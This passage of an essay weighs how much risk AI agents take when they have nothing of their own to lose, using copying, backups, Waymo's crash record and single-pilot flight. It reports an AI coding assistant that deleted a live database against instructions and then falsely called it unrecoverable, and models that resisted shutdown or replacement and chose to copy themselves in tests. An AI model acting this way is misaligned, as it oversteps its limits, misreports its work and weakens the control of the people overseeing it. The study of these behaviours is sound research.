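In the formula, keeping the risk on people raises L for whoever decides to use the agent, and giving machines something to lose raises L for the agent itself. People who prefer a machine with nothing to lose leave its L near zero and rely entirely on w.

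To be as careful as the selfish pilot, an agent needs to give each passenger's life a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of passengers. That is 0.002 for an airliner with 500 passengers but 1 for an air taxi with a single passenger, which means valuing the passenger's life as highly as the pilot values his own. With a weight of 0.01, the agent would accept a risk of 1 in 3,500 to the air taxi's passenger. Taking the pilot off a small aircraft therefore removes more protection than taking him off a large one.

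Passengers can also check that a pilot is on board, but they cannot see an agent's weight w. If training left w at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, an agent carrying 100 people would accept a 1 in 3,500 risk of crashing. If it took that risk on every flight, it would still have a 75% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash.

The selfish pilot's limit is not very safe by modern standards. A pilot who accepted a 1 in 350,000 risk in every hour he flew would have fatal accidents about 47 times as often as American airlines do. Airlines do better partly because their procedures stop pilots from making this trade. The formula also assumes that the decision-maker knows p. A person or machine that thinks a storm is ten times safer than it is will take ten times as much risk as intended.

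### What copying changes

Suppose an agent can add 10% to a day's output by skipping a safety step, but doing so has a 5% chance of destroying the agent and that day's work.

An agent that nobody can replace should not make a habit of skipping the step. At a 5% risk of loss each day, its chance of surviving 100 days is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average it would produce about 21 days' worth of output over that time, compared with 100 if it never skipped the step. Skipping the step once raises its average output for that day but puts every later day's output at risk, so it should do so only on the last day.

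If 100 copies of an agent each take the gamble once, about 95 survive and produce 1.1 days' output each, for a total of about 104.5, compared with 100 if none had gambled. There is about a 3% chance of losing enough copies to bring the total below 100. The operators can then copy a survivor five times and do the same the next day.

An airline that could replace its pilots as easily might make the same calculation, but its pilots would refuse to fly. Their refusal protects passengers from the airline as well as from the pilots' own mistakes. Copies that expect to lose nothing don't have that reason to refuse.

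The filter effect does little to improve the copies that remain. If all 100 copies have the same weights and take the same gamble, the five that fail are no more reckless than the 95 that survive. To make the copies more careful, the operators would have to study the failures and change the weights.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how far copying could protect something from destruction. If each copy has a probability µ of being destroyed in a given period, independently of the others, the chance of losing all N in that period is µ^N. With a 5% risk per copy, ten copies would all be destroyed in the same period about once in ten trillion periods.

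Any fixed number of copies would still all fail eventually, but Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number has to grow only with the logarithm of time for the information to have some chance of lasting forever. For example, suppose each copy has a 5% chance of failing each year, and the owner immediately replaces any that fail while another survives. If the owner starts with one copy, keeps two from the tenth year, three from the hundredth and so on, there is about a 40% chance that the information will never be lost.

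These calculations fail if the copies share a flaw. Suppose the 5% is the chance that skipping the safety step triggers a fault in the weights, which would destroy every copy that skipped it that day. The average output is still 104.5, because there is a 95% chance of producing 110. But each day now carries a 5% chance of losing all 100 copies, so the chance that any survive 100 such days is 0.6%, the same as for the one irreplaceable agent.

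Copies lose much of their protective value even when only some of them share the same fate. Sandberg and Armstrong calculate that if nine out of ten copies are always lost together, the chance of losing all ten is µ^2, or 1 in 400, instead of 1 in ten trillion. They expect risks that affect every copy to matter far more in practice than separate accidents that happen to coincide. Even if the company has stored the weights safely elsewhere, 100 new instances started from them will have the same flaw.

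Restoring an agent does not undo harm to people outside the system either. If each of the five lost copies had been flying an air taxi with one passenger, the company could have five new copies flying that afternoon, but five people would be dead. Together they would have lost about 1.75 million hours of life, for a gain of 108 hours (4.5 days) of output.

Some harm to other people is reversible, though. Arbel and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing, and then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. In work like this, people can lower H by keeping copies of whatever the agent could damage, but they can't keep a copy of a passenger.

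### Death as a state with no way out

When an airliner crash kills everyone on board, the pilot and passengers all enter an absorbing state, meaning one that nobody can leave. If an AI agent was flying the plane and engineers can restart it, only the passengers have entered that state.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies what death would mean to an ideal learning machine. At each step the machine acts, then receives an observation and a number called a reward. It always chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. No real computer could run it, but it is simple enough to prove things about.

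"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines an agent's death as receiving no more observations or rewards and taking no more actions. It proves that, for the idealized reinforcement learning agents it studies, this is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of zero. Such an agent therefore values death at zero even though its designers never specified a value.

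If death is worth zero, a machine whose rewards are all positive will avoid an action that means certain death, because any other future is worth more. A machine whose rewards are all negative will choose death if it can. Suppose a machine expects a reward of 0.6 at each of the next ten steps. It would lose 6 by dying now. If the designers subtracted 1 from every reward, it would expect −0.4 at each step, or −4 in total, and would do better to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which option is best, because every option gets worse by the same amount, but here the value of death stays at zero.

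Designers can avoid this accident by explicitly including death and choosing its reward. The result also fits Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment, in which a well-fed agent lost nothing when the run ended.

Martin and colleagues proved these results for a machine that already knows how its surroundings work. A machine that has to learn about them can never learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by thinking that an action is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 5% chance of death each time. After surviving it 20 times, it puts the chance that the action is dangerous at about 26%. After 100 times, the figure is 0.6%. Each time it survives a dangerous action, it becomes more confident that the action is safe, so it stays wary only of things it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

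Copies could correct this mistake if someone collects their records. When 100 copies each take a 5% risk of being lost, every survivor has a clean record, but an operator who counts them can see that some are missing. An instance restored from a backup made before an accident also has a clean record, so it will probably make the same choice again unless someone tells it what happened.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, to make a machine want to die. It would then destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could become a greater threat. They recognise that such a machine would also be dangerous. If it were flying an airliner, its wish to die would give it a reason to crash, as the Germanwings co-pilot's did.

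These results do not show how today's agents regard being shut down. A trained language model does not usually receive rewards as it works, so its attitude to shutdown depends on what it learned in training, which may include its idea of what it is.

### Which agent would be lost

People who ask whether a crash would destroy an AI agent can mean several different things by "the agent", and the answers differ.

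| What counts as the agent | Would one crash end it? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The running instance | Yes | Its process stopping |
| The record of its work or conversation | Only if nobody had saved the record | Losing every copy of the record |
| The weights | No | Deleting every copy |
| The model family | No | Losing its last member |
| The deployment, such as one airline's automatic pilot | Only if the airline withdrew it | Withdrawing it for good |
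| The goal | Only if nothing else was pursuing it | Every system abandoning it |

Philosophers disagree about what in an AI system has a mind, if anything does. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He thinks this entity can continue even if another model takes over the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that a change of model brings in a new individual. An agent that moved to new weights halfway through a flight would be the same agent on the first view and a different one on the second.

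Courts need a more practical way to identify an agent. Arbel and colleagues, who proposed companies run by AI agents, suggest using its goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so a court has to punish Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and transfer her money to Betty before a court can take it, so the court has to punish both.

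Copies of a model could resemble either pair. If they all want a job done and do not mind which of them does it, losing one hardly matters to the rest. But a goal can be personal. Arbel and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and would not be satisfied if a friend climbed it instead. Similarly, an agent that wanted to be the one helping a user could mind being stopped even if a copy took over. Arbel and colleagues therefore doubt that preserving a model's weights would reassure an agent whose goals belonged to one instance.

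It may be hard to tell which kind of goal an agent has, because two instances can behave alike but want different things. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting computations as a way to avoid counting individuals. Aviation similarly measures accidents per flying hour, which does not require knowing how many pilots were involved. Such a rate is enough to show whether a fleet is dangerous, but not which part of it a penalty would influence.

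### What models say about their copies

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of itself affects what it tries to protect. They trained separate versions of five existing models to use "I" to mean the model's weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model was and when it would end, but expressed no wish to survive.

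Even so, the trained versions became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. When a maintainer proposed ending it, they refused on average 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models. They mostly did not become more protective of other things.

Hao and Ho then asked whether an identical system running elsewhere was "me". Fewer than 1% of the untrained models' answers were yes. They also asked whether a maintainer could shut the model down and give its work to a replacement. The table shows the average results for versions with four of the ideas.

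| What the model had learned that it was | Called an identical copy "me" | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A model that identifies with its weights behaves like the agent with an hourly checkpoint: a crash is no threat to it because it loses only one instance. Models that identify with their instance are closest to a human pilot, because the crash would end what they take to be themselves. But these models also refused nearly nine times in ten to let an identical copy take over. If engineers gave an automatic pilot this view of itself to make it fear crashing, it might also resist being switched off after landing.

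Models that can accept losing an instance may still be too willing to copy or continue themselves. When offered the chance to make an extra copy of themselves that would not help with the task, the untrained models agreed 15% of the time, while versions that identified with something copyable agreed 42% to 53% of the time. When they could decide how to set up a more capable successor, versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. The untrained models gave the successor to the operator 96% of the time.

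These results are all answers to imagined situations with a fixed list of options. No model could copy itself or stop a shutdown, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results show that a few facts about identity can change a model's answers about what it would protect, but not that it would act on those answers.

In Palisade's shutdown tests, models had more opportunity to act. They resisted more when warned that they would never run again and that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take the increase as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. That may be right, but the warning also made the shutdown sound more final and dramatic, and either change could have had an effect.

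*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studied a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Telling models that they were playing against themselves, rather than "another AI agent", changed their contributions in five or six of nine pairings of prompts. The direction of the change depended on the instructions. In the two-player version, most of the models contributed less when playing a supposed copy if the prompt stressed the common good, and more if it stressed selfishness, but the differences were small.

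Another comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), found that most models cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. This may not mean that they care about copies, since two instances of a model that usually cooperates will usually cooperate with each other, whoever they think they are playing.

### What a restore does not give back

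The most detailed account of how copyable minds might treat risk is about emulated people. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) imagines a future in which companies scan human brains, run them on computers and copy the best workers many times. He expects these emulations, or "ems", to be able to afford a saved copy for at least every five minutes of their experience. Most would be temporary copies that end after a short task, and they would regard the task as a part of their life they chose not to remember.

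By the formula, an em that could lose only five minutes and cared about nobody else would accept any risk for an hour's gain. But Hanson says that although ems need not fear death, they would fear war, which could destroy many copies and the computers they run on. They would also fear the theft of a copy of their mind, which could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. Saving a copy protects an em from accidents but increases the risk of theft.

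Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan that would be liable for its members. Shared liability is also the remedy for twins who care equally about each other's success. He thinks saved copies could also help courts work out what an em had known and intended. Investigators might restart an AI agent from just before an accident and see what it does, which nobody can do with a dead pilot. But Hanson bases his predictions about fear on what people are like, so they are weak evidence about language models.

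The longer an agent goes between backups, the more it can lose. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who dies while parachuting and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. Five months is about 3,650 hours, so a selfish Shriya would accept a 1 in 3,650 risk of death to gain an hour, nearly 100 times the risk the selfish pilot would accept. Schwitzgebel suggests that the backup may explain why she was so willing to jump.

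The restored Shriya lacks more than five months of memories. She may have made promises that she cannot remember, and Schwitzgebel asks whether she should go to prison for a crime committed after the backup. An ordinary AI agent raises the same difficulty without being conscious. After a restore, it may not know that it agreed to deliver something or that it just caused an accident. People can tell it, but only if someone kept a separate record.

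An agent can also lose things that are not stored in it. After an accident, its operators might cancel its passwords or stop it from controlling aircraft, and restoring the agent would not bring back those permissions. If it had 2,000 hours left on a project that it cared about finishing, it would lose those hours along with its access, so it would be about as careful as the selfish surgeon.

Being one of many copies could even increase the loss. If a crash grounded 1,000 copies of an automatic pilot for 30 days, they would lose 720,000 hours of flying, about twice what the selfish pilot would lose by dying. An agent that counted all those hours as its own loss would accept a risk of only about 1 in 720,000, even with nobody on board.

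But the prospect of grounding would make the agent careful only if the operator were willing to ground the whole fleet, and the agent expected this and cared about the work of its copies. A pilot's death does not depend on anyone's decision to punish him. An agent that cared only about its own next hour would still take the risk, and an agent that had learned to value the fleet's work might also take it if it expected the operator to keep the fleet flying.

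## Driverless cars and pilotless aircraft as a test

Waymo runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. A crash that killed a passenger would not harm the software that drives the car. If people kept others safe mainly because they feared for themselves, Waymo's cars should be more dangerous than human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car.

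| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 86% |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. They are based on the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as exact. The first is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

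The human crash rates come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The pedestrian figures are especially useful for judging shared danger because a driver who hits a pedestrian is rarely hurt. Drivers don't share a pedestrian's danger, just as surgeons don't share a patient's. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

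Drivers risk being hurt themselves when they run off the road or hit a pole. Human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag over this distance, and Waymo's cars had none. Presumably few of those drivers would have been indifferent to dying, but they may have been drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which fear does not reliably prevent.

### Checks by outsiders

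Waymo made this comparison itself. Its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The crash reports are public because federal rules require companies to file them, but the mileage is Waymo's own figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, announced its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report much smaller bumps than human drivers do, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They found 159 such crashes among 1,692 records from several companies. Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of them, over about 50 million miles to the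 end of 2024.

On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The study is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, and it relied on Waymo's mileage because no other company publishes enough.

The 35% figure for San Francisco is much lower than Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes there, but the two measure different things. IIHS counted crashes without injuries, covered an earlier period and compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area. IIHS and Waymo agree that the cars crash less, but the size of the difference in any one city depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

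Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes involving driverless vehicles happened with nobody aboard. An empty car has no occupants to injure, and Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes hurt someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, which is a good answer because the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as the reduction in injuries.

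### What the record cannot show

Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's distance. By chance, they would have been involved in one or none about a sixth of the time. *Data*, a news report on the Phoenix service, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle.

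The results also don't cover freeways, snowy cities, or software that Waymo has yet to release. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. The figures pool every software version since the service began, so a fault in the newest one could take months to show up in them.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the common objection that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because some people drive old cars or drive badly, while Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than recent models driven by people, so newer cars do not seem to explain the difference.

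A passenger might want to know whether Waymo is safer than a sober, experienced taxi driver, but Waymo says no public data would allow that comparison. Waymo's record shows that a car with no driver at risk can be safer than ordinary drivers, but a careful driver might still be safer than the car.

### Where the caution comes from

Some of the caution is in how the cars drive. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, and software does not get drunk or sleepy. The company tests each new version before release, partly by comparing it with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The company ran these simulations itself, so they are weaker evidence than the road record.

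A car that cannot make sense of a situation can stop and ask a person in a remote assistance centre. If a fault shows up later, the company can issue a recall, which for software usually means an update to every car.

In the threshold model's terms, the cars have almost nothing of their own to lose, so their caution has to come from the weight that engineers gave to harm to people. But Waymo, which employs the engineers, has plenty to lose, because it needs permits and willing passengers and can be sued. That still counts as exposure under Taleb and Sandis's broad definition, and nobody has tested the cars of a company with nothing to lose.

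### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin had recorded similar cases. According to a letter quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), one car drove past while a student was still in the road.

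Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. But the school district said five more violations happened in November after updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it solved the problem, and Waymo refused.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car did stop for a bus in Austin. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), federal investigators found that the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

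In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, although Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The rate of incidents per encounter with a bus could still have fallen, because the fleet was growing and the period after the update may have been longer than the period before it.

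No one was hit in the Austin incidents. Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and points out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports two dozen or more Waymo violations by late January, about half a school year. If human drivers were still committing about 10,000 a year, Waymo was doing better only if its cars made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles meeting a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share.

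Passing a stopped school bus endangers children but rarely the driver, so human drivers stop because of the law, cameras on the buses and concern for children, not for their own safety. Waymo's cars needed a clear rule and a reliable way to recognise when it applied. A year after the first federal investigation, regulators were still not sure that the company had provided both.

### What Cruise lost

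Cruise, a General Motors company that competed with Waymo, lost its business after one crash. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Teoh and colleagues say this probably injured her further.

Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and the software did so because it had misclassified this one. A driver who had just seen a woman disappear under the car would have stayed still without any thought of personal danger. So the taxi lacked information that a person would have had.

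California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the state's regulator said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped paying for the taxi service in December 2024. The suspension was a much heavier penalty than most fines, and it gave Waymo and other operators a reason to be careful and to be open with regulators. But it came after the injury, and it worked only because officials eventually saw the full video.

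### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft makers want to let one pilot fly a long-haul airliner alone during the cruise, for two hours or more at a time, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea from researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in June 2025.

EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at work. It listed five concerns:

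- The lone pilot might collapse without anyone noticing.
- He might become tired or drowsy.
- The other pilot would be groggy after waking.
- Nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions.
- He would need to use the toilet.

The evidence on whether one pilot can safely fly while the other sleeps is mixed. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, but its own simulator experiment, which involved few pilots, found no effect on how crews performed. Crews did report difficulty working together again after an emergency had interrupted one pilot's sleep. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. The study therefore found the case for safety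 incomplete, but it did not show that the plan is dangerous.

EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It plans to first test new cockpit technology on flights with two working pilots.

Pilots' unions welcomed the findings. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the United Nations aviation agency that flying alone would bring higher workload, uncorrected errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security risks. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots say safety must not give way to "commercial convenience". They also have jobs to protect, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Doctors make a similar case in *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), although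 Simons also worked on the EASA study, so the two are not fully independent.

None of these arguments depends on shared danger. Both pilots would still be on board and would die in a crash. The lone pilot would have every reason to stay awake but might fall asleep anyway. As for security, the Germanwings co-pilot was alone in the cockpit when he crashed the plane, and a second pilot might have stopped him.

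Four of EASA's five concerns are about the needs and weaknesses of a human body, so they would disappear if a machine flew the aircraft by itself. The fifth would remain, because nobody would be there to check the machine's decisions. This does not make a pilotless airliner a good idea, since the machine would have to cope with rare emergencies that pilots now handle. A Waymo car can usually stop and wait for help when its software can't resolve a situation, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

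Airline crews are also much harder to beat on safety than ordinary drivers. American airlines average one fatal accident every 16.3 million flight hours, so a pilotless fleet would have to fly about 49 million hours without one before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 13 years to reach that total.

### Would passengers board?

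Joslin's account of travellers' reluctance fits a 2017 survey by the Swiss bank UBS, in which 54% of about 8,000 people said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. But what people say about something they have never tried may not predict what they would do. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, according to Infobae, although passengers can get out of a car more easily than an aircraft.

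The surveys also do not show why people refuse. Some may want a pilot who would die with them, while others may doubt that a computer can land in a storm. Researchers could separate these reasons by offering people a pilotless flight with the airline's chief engineer aboard as a passenger, sharing the danger but unable to touch the controls. If the engineer's presence made many more people willing to board, shared fate would matter to passengers for its own sake, or at least as a sign of good faith.

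### Work that has no mileage

Waymo's record is encouraging for AI agents because it shows that people can build a machine that protects others without fearing for itself. But driving has features that most office and software work lacks.

Crashes are relatively easy to count, but Teoh and colleagues still had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, and they say the method cannot keep up as fleets grow. An agent that answers customers, pays invoices and edits code has no obvious equivalent of miles driven. Its operator could divide its mistakes by hours, tasks or money handled, and each would give a different rate. There is usually no human rate to compare it with either, because few employers know how often their staff make the same mistakes.

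Many of the harms agents cause are also easy to miss. A pedestrian hit by a car will usually complain, but a client may never learn that an agent left a clause out of a contract. OpenAI did not notice the break-in at Hugging Face at the time. Missed mistakes can also make a dangerous agent look safe. Suppose one agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 10,000 tasks and its operator finds them all, while another makes 20 in as many tasks and its operator finds only 5. The second will appear twice as safe as the first, although it is twice as dangerous.

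The rules for AI agents are also less settled than the rules for driving. A driver's duty at a school bus can be stated in one sentence, and Waymo still struggled to make its cars follow it every time. An agent told to cut a company's costs would meet many situations that nobody had written a rule for, and it could also do damage without breaking any rule.

The comparison works best for narrow jobs in which the worst outcomes automatically leave a record, as a crash does when an airbag deploys. An operator can count payments to the wrong account, deleted databases and logins to systems that the agent had no permission to use. Regulators could require companies to report these events along with the amount of work their agents did. The amount of work would be the equivalent of miles driven, which federal rules still do not require driverless car companies to report. These counts would miss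 harm that builds up slowly, such as the harm from poor advice that a client follows for years.
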